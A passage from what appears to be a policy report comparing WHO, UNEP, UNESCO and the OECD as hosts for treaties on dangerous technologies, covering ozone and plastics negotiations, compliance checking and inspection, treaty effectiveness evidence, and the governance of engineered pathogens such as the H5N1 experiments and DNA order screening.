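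If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and ratification goes as quickly as it did for the tobacco convention, the Pandemic Agreement will take effect in early 2029, more than seven years after the decision to negotiate. It could easily take longer, because the agreement needs 60 ratifications and the tobacco convention needed only 40.

Negotiators postponed the hardest issue so that they could adopt the rest of the text in 2025. They tied signature to the annex to reassure developing countries that others could not accept the parts they liked and ignore vaccine sharing. As a result, one unresolved dispute holds up every other duty, including those on laboratory safety.

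### The ozone treaties

The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on any chemical. It could enter into force without a further agreement, and the conference that adopted it asked UNEP to convene talks on a protocol. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the late 1990s.

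Halving CFC use, as the Montreal Protocol originally required, would not have saved the ozone layer. The protocol succeeded because its parties could tighten it quickly. A procedure called adjustment lets them change the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. Parties do not have to ratify the new limit and cannot opt out of it. It binds all of them six months after the depositary sends out notice.

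The parties used this procedure in 1990 to replace the 50% cut in CFCs with a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. Controlling a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted one in Kigali in 2016 to reduce HFCs, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate.

This division would suit a treaty on technology fairly well. Parties could adjust a threshold, such as the containment level for a type of experiment, without waiting for ratification, while adding a new category of technology would need each state's consent. But governments might resist, because they could be bound by future limits they voted against.

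The protocol also has a procedure for states that do not comply. A committee of ten parties examines the case, which can begin with a government reporting its own difficulties. The committee recommends a response to the full meeting of the parties, which can offer help, issue a warning or suspend the state's privileges under the treaty. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The parties restricted its exports of the chemicals, foreign donors paid to close its factories, and production stopped at the end of 2000.

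Money made the limits acceptable to poorer countries, which also received an extra ten years to comply. Since 1991, a special fund has paid their additional cost of switching to other chemicals. Seven developed and seven developing countries run the fund and have approved more than $4 billion in projects. The parties have cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

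### Plastics

UNEP has had much less success with plastics. In March 2022, the UN Environment Assembly decided to open talks on a treaty against plastic pollution, with a two-year timetable, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). After sessions failed in 2024 and 2025, talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027, five years after the decision to negotiate. The mercury negotiators agreed on their text in about four years.

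The main dispute is whether the treaty should limit plastic production. About 100 countries want it to address the growth in production, and the European Union rejects a treaty that deals only with waste. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit, since most plastic comes from oil and gas.

Julio Cordano, who chairs the plastics treaty talks, has written a paper of possible treaty articles to break the deadlock. According to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, the paper includes wording that delegates could use to exclude production, or only levels of production, from the treaty. It also includes an optional exemption for measures that a country considers necessary for its national security. Cordano thinks the differences can be resolved. Environmental groups accuse him of favouring the oil producers,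 and Juan Carlos Monterrey, who has negotiated for Panama, told the Associated Press that the paper moves governments further from a treaty.

Both sides cite the 2022 mandate, which calls for an approach covering the "full life cycle" of plastics. Supporters of limits read this as including production, while the other side wants the treaty's text to exclude production. Governments opening talks on a technology could avoid such an argument by stating in the mandate whether negotiators may restrict development itself or only harmful uses. Some governments might then refuse to open the talks, but their disagreement would be clear much earlier.

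### Geoengineering

UNEP's members could not agree even to study geoengineering. A Swiss proposal that failed in 2019 would have asked UNEP to assess the technologies and how governments might control them. The United States preferred to leave the assessment to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and governments also disagreed about how strongly to mention precaution.

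Switzerland tried again in 2024 with a narrower proposal for an expert group on methods of reflecting sunlight. This time, African governments and some in Latin America and the Pacific wanted the resolution to favour an agreement not to use the technology. They feared that an expert group would make the technology look respectable. Other governments would not accept that wording, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal.

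UNEP's staff had already published a review by independent experts in 2023 without a resolution. But governments have little reason to act on a review they did not request.

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity had more success in 2010, when they asked governments to prevent geoengineering that might harm biodiversity, apart from small experiments, until adequate scientific evidence justified it. The decision is not binding. It may have been easier to reach because the United States is not a party and could not block it. But this also means that a country with some of the most advanced research never agreed to it.

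### UNESCO's conventions and declarations

UNESCO has concluded many conventions, but nearly all concern culture or education. Besides those in the table, they cover matters such as stolen cultural property, shipwrecks and the recognition of university degrees. On the ethics of new technologies, its members have consistently chosen soft law:

| Year | Text | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Human genome and human rights | Declaration |
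| 2003 | Human genetic data | Declaration |
| 2005 | Bioethics and human rights | Declaration |
| 2021 | Ethics of AI | Recommendation |
| 2025 | Ethics of neurotechnology | Recommendation |

The 1997 declaration is worded as a ban on human reproductive cloning but creates no legal duty. The recommendation of November 2025 covers neurotechnology, meaning devices that measure or alter brain and nervous system activity. Under it, governments should protect the privacy of brain data, take special care with children, and guard against employers using the devices to monitor staff. Governments commissioned it in 2023 and adopted it two years later, so UNESCO can respond to a new technology fairly quickly if the result is not binding.

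The anti-doping convention is an exception. It commits governments to act against banned drugs and methods in sport. The list of what is banned is kept by the World Anti-Doping Agency, which governments and sports organisations run together. When the agency changes the list, UNESCO notifies the parties, and the change takes effect after 45 days unless two thirds of them object. A single government can also opt out of a change. The list already includes gene doping, the use of genetic techniques to improve performance.

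UNESCO has hosted a binding treaty against doping in sport, with a technical list that experts update every year. A treaty on dangerous experiments could use the same method. The politics would be harder, because many governments would defend their research laboratories or military programmes, while few lose anything important when an athlete fails a drug test. Countries also had a strong incentive to join the doping convention, since staying out could have hurt their chances of hosting major sporting events.

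### OECD decisions on chemical data

The OECD's most successful binding rule on a technical subject is its 1981 decision on the mutual acceptance of data. Before a company can sell a new chemical or pesticide, regulators usually require safety tests, and without the decision it might have to repeat them in every country. The system works as follows:

1. The company's laboratory uses a test method from the OECD's published guidelines.
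2. It follows the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice, which cover how staff plan, record and store a study.
3. National inspectors check that the laboratory complies.
4. Regulators in the other participating countries must accept the results.

Governments do not have to draw the same conclusion from the same tests, so one country may ban a chemical that another allows. The decision has lasted partly because it calls for governments to trust one another's evidence but leaves each free to choose how much risk to accept.

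Since 1997, countries outside the OECD have been able to join the system on equal terms once they show that their inspections are good enough. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have joined, but China has not. Joining saves money because a country's laboratories can sell test results that regulators elsewhere in the system must accept. In 2019, the OECD estimated that the system saves governments and companies more than €309 million a year.

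The OECD later extended the system to nanomaterials without a new treaty. It set up a working party on them in 2006 and organised tests of common ones such as nanosilver and carbon nanotubes. In 2013, its council recommended that members regulate nanomaterials under their existing chemical laws and use the OECD's test guidelines, adapted where necessary. Once the OECD adapts a guideline, the binding decision of 1981 covers results from the new method.

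This is an efficient but not especially fast way to bring an emerging technology under existing law. One of the first guidelines written specifically for nanomaterials, on how nanoparticles disperse in water, appeared only in 2017. The approach also depends on a reliable test. Toxicologists could build on decades of experience with chemicals, but nobody has a comparably settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system is safe.

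The OECD has also restricted substances, which the data decision does not do. In 1973, its council required members to stop using PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, except in a few types of equipment. The Stockholm Convention banned PCB production worldwide only when it took effect in 2004. The OECD, a small organisation of industrial countries, acted three decades earlier, when its members made most of the world's PCBs.

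### What a record predicts

A good record could mean that the host is skilled, or that governments brought it problems they were already close to solving. The best way to tell which is to compare how the same host handled different problems, and then how different hosts handled the same problem.

UNEP offers the clearest comparison between problems because it both prepared the ozone treaties and convened the plastics talks, with very different results. In the 1980s, a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, came to support international limits in 1986 and was developing substitutes, and the American government pressed for a strong treaty. Plastic has many more producers and uses, most of it has no cheap replacement, and the United States and other countries oppose limits on production. These differences could explain the results even if UNEP's staff did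 equally good work both times.

Leadership and the number of governments involved may also help explain why UNEP has had more success with ozone than with plastics. Mostafa Tolba, who led UNEP from 1975 to 1992, brought the main governments together informally and offered them compromises of his own, and participants in the ozone talks gave him much of the credit. Cordano is using similar methods on plastics, so far with less success. The plastics talks also involve more governments. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on the day of its adoption, and most others joined later. UNEP might therefore do better with plastics if fewer governments had to accept the first text.

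UNESCO, the UN General Assembly and the Council of Europe all took up human cloning, but only the Council of Europe produced a binding treaty. UNESCO's members declared against reproductive cloning in 1997. The Council of Europe adopted a binding ban on it in 1998, which took effect in 2001 for the European states that ratified it. In 2001, France and Germany asked the General Assembly to start work on a binding ban. Almost every government opposed the cloning of babies, but they could not agree on whether to also ban the cloning of embryos for medical research. In 2005 the Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. UNESCO's preference for soft law therefore cannot fully explain the lack of a worldwide treaty, since the General Assembly did not conclude one either.

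In the Pandemic Agreement talks, too, poorer countries want a guaranteed return for sharing pathogens, and richer ones want to protect their companies and researchers. The arguments over vaccines at the General Assembly in October 2026 suggest that moving the talks to another host would not change those interests.

There are too few cases to measure how much the host body affects whether a treaty is concluded, and governments do not assign problems to hosts at random. A missing treaty can also mean that nobody tried. UNESCO's members, for example, have never seriously attempted a binding treaty on dangerous research, so the lack of one does not count as a failure.

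A host's past successes are thus weak evidence that governments will agree on something new, but better evidence of the host's practical ability. UNEP's staff know how to support a treaty whose limits change often, the OECD's know how to check that laboratories in different countries work to the same standard, and WHO's have run a system for reporting outbreaks for decades. Governments can borrow many of the legal techniques without using the same host. For example, the ozone adjustment rule comes from the text of the Montreal Protocol, not from any power of UNEP, so negotiators could write it into a laboratory treaty at WHO.

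## Checking compliance: staff, money and inspection

Once a treaty is in force, each party will want to know whether the others are keeping to it. Treaties use four main methods of checking:

- Self-reporting: each government describes what it has done to carry out the treaty.
- Peer review: officials from other member states question the government, visit the country and publish their findings.
- External evaluation by invitation: independent experts assess the country, but only if its government asks them to come.
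- Inspection by right: the treaty entitles international inspectors to enter certain sites, so a government that turns them away breaks the treaty.

The table shows which methods the four bodies use today, either themselves or through treaties they service.

| Body | Self-reporting | Peer review | Evaluation by invitation | Inspection by right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Yearly reports on readiness for outbreaks | No | Yes, on readiness for outbreaks | No |
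| UNESCO | Reports on conventions and recommendations | No | Visits to World Heritage sites | No |
| UNEP | Reports under environmental treaties | Limited; committees of parties examine some reports | Rarely | No |
| OECD | Questionnaires | Yes, on bribery and many economic policies | Some policy reviews | No |

The closest WHO comes to an inspection system is its periodic inspection of the two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, that hold the last official stocks of smallpox virus. These visits depend on World Health Assembly resolutions and the consent of the two governments, so the US withdrawal from WHO makes future visits to the US laboratory uncertain.

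UNESCO has no right of entry either, but the committee that runs the World Heritage Convention can remove a site from its list. It removed Dresden's Elbe Valley in 2009 because the city was building a bridge there. The penalty has some force because governments want the prestige of a listing, but few would see prestige in a register of dangerous laboratories.

### Peer review under the Anti-Bribery Convention

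The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention requires each party to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials, even when the bribery takes place abroad. *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine completed its accession in December 2026, becoming the 47th party.

The parties check one another through the OECD's Working Group on Bribery. OECD (2024) describes four phases:

1. Phase 1 examines whether the country's laws meet the convention's standard.
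2. Phase 2 examines whether the country has the structures to enforce those laws, and how it applies them.
3. Phase 3, which began in 2010, follows up the weaknesses found earlier and looks at actual enforcement.
4. Phase 4, which began in 2016, concentrates on enforcement and on advice the country has not yet followed.

Two other countries lead each review. In Phase 4, the government answers a questionnaire, and the examiners then visit for two to four days to meet officials, companies and campaign groups. The whole working group discusses their draft and adopts a report by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block it. The OECD publishes the report, and the government must reply in writing within two years.

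If a government still does too little, the working group can write to its ministers, send a delegation or issue a public statement. It can also warn businesses to look more carefully at companies from that country. It cannot fine anyone. In early 2025, it sent a high-level mission to Slovenia, which then committed to legal reforms. The group was also concerned that Mexico had no foreign bribery investigations, and asked the country to report back by December (OECD, 2025).

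There is fairly good evidence that the reviews changed behaviour. Transparency International's *OECD Anti-Bribery Convention at 25* credits the reviews and pressure from campaigners with reforms such as Britain's Bribery Act of 2010. Transparency International was one of those campaigners, but case counts also support the claim. *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026) found that parties pursued 641 bribery cases from 2010 to 2014, up from 259 in the previous five years.

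Companies seem to have responded to Phase 3. Jensen and Malesky (2018), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, surveyed foreign firms in Vietnam. To protect managers who admitted to bribery, they gave each manager a list of activities and asked only how many applied. Some lists included bribery and others did not, so the difference between the average answers showed how common it was. After Phase 3 began, firms from the convention's member states reduced their bribery relative to competitors from elsewhere.

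Crippa and colleagues tested the same idea worldwide, using records of 1,445 alleged cases from 2000 to 2019. A country with energetic prosecutors can look more corrupt than it is, so they used only the 658 cases that first came to light outside the company's home country. Where firms from countries in Phase 3 had few competitors from other countries, their recorded bribery fell by an amount roughly equal to its earlier average. The data include only bribery that somebody discovered, so the size of the fall is hard to take literally, but its direction agrees with the Vietnamese survey.

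They also found that bribery shifted to competitors. Firms from countries that had not entered Phase 3, most of which were outside the convention, bribed more where they competed with firms that had become more careful. Where competition was strongest, they added nearly twice as many bribery cases as the more careful firms eliminated. This is some of the best evidence that a partial treaty can move harmful conduct instead of ending it. The comparison fits AI companies competing for the same customers better than it fits virologists, who seldom gain business when a foreign laboratory stops an experiment.

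The reviews have not made every government enforce its law. OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026) reports that, by the end of 2024, the parties had punished at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery through criminal proceedings. But 16 parties had never reported a penalty of any kind. Some of them have few multinational companies, which may be part of the reason. Criminal penalties against individuals also fell from about 30 a year up to 2021 to about 22 a year afterwards.

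Progress can also reverse. Transparency International counted four active enforcers in 2014 and seven in 2018. By 2022 it found only two among 47 leading exporters, the United States and Switzerland, according to Compliance Chief 360's *Transparency International foreign bribery enforcement at historic low*. In February 2025, President Trump paused enforcement of the American law against foreign bribery, on which the convention had built. The other parties could criticise the pause but not overturn it. Nephew (2026) argues in *A Year Later* that the pause and staff cuts weakened American enforcement and leadership.

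A similar system could show whether a country had a working licensing scheme for laboratories or AI developers. It would be much less likely to uncover a secret programme, because the examiners spend only a few days in the country and a government can withhold anything its own laws protect. That would often include military research and trade secrets.

### WHO's evaluations by invitation

The International Health Regulations require governments to report on their capacity to handle outbreaks, and WHO collects these reports every year. Since 2016, WHO has also offered voluntary Joint External Evaluations. According to WHO's *Joint External Evaluation*, a country first assesses itself, and an independent team then evaluates it with a standard tool. The tool covers 19 areas, including laboratory safety and security.

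More than 100 countries have taken part, some twice. Laos volunteered for a second evaluation in March 2025, which used an edition of the evaluation tool that WHO revised after COVID-19. Eritrea and Zimbabwe hosted teams later that year.

Because the process is voluntary, officials have less reason to hide problems, and they can use the results to ask donors for help. But a government with something to hide can decline to take part. The evaluations also measure what a country can do, which can differ greatly from what it does. The United States scored well in 2016 and then lost more than a million people to COVID-19. It had good laboratories and detailed plans, but the scores could not predict how well its leaders would use those resources.

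WHO has one stronger tool. When doctors or the press report a possible outbreak, it can ask the government to verify the report, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. WHO still cannot investigate on the ground without the government's permission. The international team that studied the origins of COVID-19 reached Wuhan only in January 2021, a year after the outbreak became known, and worked on terms agreed with China.

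### Inspection by right

Two organisations outside the four have stronger powers. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their material and let the agency's inspectors measure it, seal it and watch it with cameras.

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors used to concentrate on declared sites, and they missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Most states have since accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at a nuclear site.

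The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces a complete ban. In 2023 its inspectors finished verifying the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and they still visit civilian chemical plants. Any party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, which the OPCW's executive council can stop only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No party has ever demanded one, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a demand in return.

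A right to inspect does not guarantee that states will comply. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, yet OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. The treaty's parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. In both cases, though, other governments had much better evidence than a questionnaire or an invited visit would have given them.

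Nuclear and chemical inspectors also have the advantage that instruments can identify and weigh materials such as uranium and nerve agents. This advantage is hard to copy. The purpose of biological laboratory equipment is less clear, which is one reason the treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors.

### Money and staff

The table gives approximate resources. The figures for UNESCO, UNEP and the OECD are rounded and reflect budgets and staffing between 2023 and 2025.

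| Body | Budget per year | Staff | Sources of money | Exposure to American cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | $2.1 billion, plus about $1 billion for emergencies and polio | 7,030 projected for June 2026 | Mostly voluntary, much of it earmarked | Lost a donor that gave 18% of its funding |
| UNESCO | About $900 million | Over 2,000 | Dues and voluntary grants | Will lose about 8% from 2027 |
| UNEP | About $500 million | Over 1,000 | About 95% voluntary | No withdrawal, but vulnerable to cuts in voluntary aid |
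| OECD | About €340 million, plus voluntary grants | Over 3,000 | Dues for the core budget | No withdrawal; the United States pays nearly a fifth of the dues |

WHO has made the deepest cuts. Its members approved a base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, down from the $5.3 billion first planned, according to WHO. Modern Diplomacy's *WHO to Cut Over 2,000 Jobs by Mid-2026 Amid Funding Gap* (2025) reported that the agency was halving its management team and expected its staff to fall from 9,401 to 7,030 over eighteen months. The smaller budget was then still $1.06 billion short of funding. Health Policy Watch's *Operational risks amidst WHO cuts* put the separate funding gap for emergency operations at $553 million in 2026, during an Ebola outbreak.

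How freely a body can spend its money matters as well as how much it has. Members' compulsory dues covered only 16% of WHO's budget in 2020 and 2021. Most of its other money comes from donors, who often earmark it for a particular disease or country. Members have since raised their dues and plan for them to cover half of the base budget by 2030–31. In a paper for its 2025 Assembly, WHO forecast an overall shortfall of $210 million but an operating deficit of $581 million. The deficit was larger mainly because most of the available money was "highly specified", so managers could not move it where they needed it.

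Earmarked gifts would be a poor way to fund inspections, since a government could stop paying when the inspectors became inconvenient. Compulsory dues are safer, but governments can fail to pay those too, as the United States has with its WHO dues.

An inspectorate need not be very expensive. The OPCW has about 500 staff and costs less than €100 million a year. The IAEA's regular budget is somewhat over €400 million, which also pays for its work on nuclear safety and medicine. WHO has no inspectors because its members never gave it the right to send them. Wilson and Baum were right in 2013 that WHO was short of money, and the shortage has since worsened, but in its richer years WHO could afford inspectors at least as easily as the OPCW could.

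### Evidence on whether treaties work

In 2022, Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada and his colleagues published a broad study of treaties' effects in the journal *PNAS*. As Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, they searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines results from many studies statistically. Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, told Nautilus that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

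The studies measured outcomes as different as pollution and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of statistical error. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report the results for six fields:

| Field | Result |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Consistent progress towards the treaties' aims |
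| Environment | No measurable effect |
| Human rights | No measurable effect; some harmful results |
| Humanitarian crises | No measurable effect |
| Maritime issues | No measurable effect |
| Security | No measurable effect |

They then looked at four kinds of clause in treaties outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no detectable difference. Only enforcement clauses made one. These allow a court, committee or other authority to impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion from a treaty body. Hoffman concluded that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

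The evidence does not establish that strong enforcement makes treaties more effective. States choose which treaties to join and which penalties to accept, so a treaty with strong enforcement may do well because its members already intended to comply. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) accepts that this selection is a problem, but argues that a treaty can attract willing states and still constrain them. A meta-analysis cannot separate the effect of selection from the effect of the treaty if the original studies did not.

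A Z-statistic can be high because the effect is large or because the study had a lot of data, so the combined figures are better evidence of whether treaties work than of how well they work. An average can also hide successes like the Montreal Protocol.

Other research is more favourable to weak forms of checking. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) notes that recent studies link governments' reports to human rights bodies with better practices. Writing a report can force officials to collect facts they would otherwise ignore, which campaigners can then use. The Anti-Bribery Convention is another partial exception, since its reviews seem to have changed behaviour even though reviewers cannot fine governments. But it is an economic treaty, so it fits Hoffman's finding for trade and finance.

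The finding on hosts has the same overlap. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties, so the difference may be due more to the subject than to the host. Smaller negotiations also tended to produce better results, possibly because negotiators in large ones weaken the text to satisfy everyone.

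The success of a treaty against catastrophes would also be hard to measure. Researchers can count bribes or cigarettes every year, but a catastrophic pandemic might not happen for decades with or without a treaty. Researchers would have to rely on indirect measures, such as the number of licensed laboratories or reported accidents, and a rise in reported accidents might mean only that people were being more honest about them.

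The study is still a good reason to worry about a treaty that relies entirely on reports and goodwill, but it is a weak argument against inspection. No authority can fairly penalise a government without evidence of a breach, and inspectors may be the only people able to provide it when work on a dangerous technology is secret. Penalties also have to be credible. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* makes this point about the chemical weapons treaty, whose parties can refer grave cases to the UN Security Council, a threat that did not stop the gas attacks in Syria.

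### A treaty with its own inspectors

A body's existing staff, money and inspection powers would matter little in choosing a host if the treaty could create its own inspectorate, and the OPCW is good evidence that it can. Governments negotiated the chemical weapons treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which has no inspectors and little money. That treaty established the OPCW, gave it rights of entry and required the parties to fund it. A preparatory commission used the four years between signature and entry into force to train inspectors and write their procedures.

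WHO's tobacco convention also has its own governing body and secretariat. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* counts this among the advantages of a treaty, but warns that negotiations are expensive and the benefits come late. A weak host could therefore still produce a treaty with strong checks. UNESCO or UNEP, for example, could host the talks without employing any inspectors.

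The host's own resources would matter more if the inspectorate stayed inside it. The tobacco treaty's secretariat, for example, has its own budget from the parties but relies on WHO's administration, and WHO's cuts could affect an inspectorate in the same position. Expertise also matters during the talks, because delegates need advice from people who have assessed laboratories to write workable rules for visiting them. WHO and the OECD have more such people than UNESCO does.

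A new inspectorate would still depend on the same governments as the existing organisations. If the United States refused to join or pay, a separate budget would not replace its money, and inspectors would have no right to enter American laboratories. Governments that have kept WHO from having inspectors for decades might also refuse to create them elsewhere.

Compliance checks could at least begin before every state was ready. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty is not in force, but its preparatory commission has built a network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force.

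## Engineered pathogens: what existing bodies cover and miss

A laboratory could release a dangerous engineered organism by accident, or someone could release one on purpose. Baum and Wilson (2013), in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, treat these as separate risks, which they call biosafety and bioweapons. International law divides them in much the same way, with health and environmental bodies dealing with accidents and disarmament bodies dealing with weapons, although the same virus can pose both risks.

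The table follows such a pathogen from the decision to create it to the outbreak.

| Stage | Main international rules | Binding? | Who administers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research decision | Biological Weapons Convention, if the purpose is hostile | Yes | Its parties, with a support unit of four |
| | WHO guidance on responsible research | No | WHO |
| DNA synthesis | Security Council resolution 1540, on keeping weapons from terrorists and other private groups | Yes, but it does not mention DNA orders | A Security Council committee |
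| | Industry and technical standards | No | Companies and standards bodies |
| Laboratory work | Convention on Biological Diversity and its Cartagena Protocol | Yes, in general terms | A secretariat under UNEP |
| | WHO laboratory manuals | No | WHO |
| Release | Cartagena Protocol, if an organism may cross a border by accident | Yes | The same secretariat |
| | Geneva Protocol of 1925 and Biological Weapons Convention, if deliberate | Yes | No permanent organisation |
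| Outbreak | International Health Regulations | Yes | WHO |

Wilson reviewed most of these treaties in 2013 and concluded that none did enough about catastrophic risks from bioengineering. His conclusion still holds, although several of the facts behind it have changed.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2026) counts 189 parties and four more states that have signed but not ratified. The latest to join were Comoros and Kiribati, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Israel has neither signed nor joined.

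Article I of the convention bans any biological agent or toxin whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", rather than listing forbidden microbes. The ban therefore covers pathogens that nobody had imagined in 1972. But it also allows a scientist to make a virus more contagious in order to study vaccines, and no one breaches the convention if that virus then escapes. Wilson thought this made the convention a poor safeguard against accidents. In 2006 and 2011 the parties recommended better laboratory safety but did not require it.

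The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking whether its parties comply. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme that included work on antibiotic-resistant anthrax. Governments later spent seven years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. According to Wilson, the Bush administration thought the system would be ineffective, harm research on defences and raise costs for biotechnology companies. The Obama administration also opposed it, arguing that a state could easily pass off weapons work as legitimate.

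A party that suspects another of a violation can call for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did both in 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The five permanent members can each veto an investigation, so a complaint to the Council is almost useless against them or their close allies.

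The convention has no organisation of its own. Its support unit, part of the UN's disarmament office, started with three staff and gained a fourth post for 2023 to 2027. The OPCW, by comparison, has about 500 staff.

### Deciding on an experiment: H5N1

In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health funded both projects.

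Baum and Wilson note that natural H5N1 had killed 60% of the people with reported infections, a higher rate than the 1918 flu. The true rate is probably lower because doctors miss mild cases. A virus that spreads among ferrets also may not spread among people. Still, if a flu virus infected a quarter of the world's eight billion people and killed only 1% of them, 20 million would die.

No international body had to approve the experiments. Supporters said the work would help the world prepare in case the virus mutated naturally, which is a peaceful purpose, so the BWC did not forbid it. Once the results were known, several parties tried to influence what happened next:

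- **The American government's advisers.** In December 2011, the US biosecurity advisory board asked the teams and the journals to leave out key details. It had no power to insist, and in March 2012 it accepted revised versions of both papers.
- **The scientists.** In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of work. It lasted a year.
- **WHO.** In February 2012, it brought together 22 people, most of them flu specialists, who favoured eventual publication in full. WHO could not enforce their view either.
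- **The Dutch government.** It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal, because European Union rules control exports with possible military uses. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012.

The journals published both papers by June. The only legal power anyone used over the Dutch paper came from trade law, and it applied after Fouchier had made the virus. Even that power was uncertain. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 because Fouchier no longer had a case to bring once he had his licence.

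Another weakness of the WHO meeting was that many participants worked in the field they were judging. Wilson had raised this problem about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where the laboratory's own physicists wrote almost all the safety reports. He argued that independent risk assessment should be compulsory for technologies that could cause a catastrophe. The comparison is imperfect because the collider caused no catastrophe, but the conflict of interest is the same.

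WHO has since published a *Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* (2022), which advises governments, funders and institutions to weigh the risks of research before and during the work. The framework is voluntary. National rules have more force but tend to apply to publicly funded research, so a privately funded laboratory could fall outside them. The United States, for example, stopped funding certain experiments on flu and coronaviruses from 2014 to 2017, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research that makes pathogens more harmful.

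Governments can disagree even over voluntary principles. At BWC talks in August 2026, delegates argued over whether and how to mention the Tianjin guidelines, a set of model principles for scientists' codes of conduct. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States wanted to delete the sentence mentioning them, Iran wanted to "take note" of them, and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

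### Ordering DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check both the customer and the requested sequence before shipping, but no treaty expressly requires them to.

Article III of the BWC forbids governments to help anyone acquire biological weapons, but Article X protects exchanges of material and information for peaceful purposes. Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to outlaw the acquisition of biological weapons by private groups and to control related materials. A government could comply by making DNA companies screen their orders, but the resolution leaves the method to each state. The Cartagena Protocol covers only living organisms, so it does not apply to DNA on its own.

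Most of the screening depends on the industry. A group of large DNA companies has applied a common protocol since 2009, and the International Organization for Standardization published a technical standard in 2024. A customer refused by one company can still look for a less careful one. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed compulsory screening, which would help within the European Union but leave the same gap elsewhere.

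The OECD has produced guidance for collections that store and distribute microbes, including advice on security, but no binding rule on DNA orders. It might be a good place to agree on one, because many of the suppliers are in its member countries and, under its system for chemical test data, national inspectors already check laboratories against a common standard. China is not a member, so Chinese suppliers would need a way to join.

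Any rule based on a fixed list of pathogens could soon become outdated, because the list would be a poor guide to newly designed ones. Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the BWC talks, opened the August session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. An agreement on screening would therefore need a way to update its technical rules without a new round of ratification.

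### Working in the laboratory

Article 8(g) of the Convention on Biological Diversity is the broadest binding rule on laboratory work with engineered organisms. It requires parties to "regulate, manage or control" the risks of using or releasing modified organisms that are likely to harm the environment, taking human health into account.

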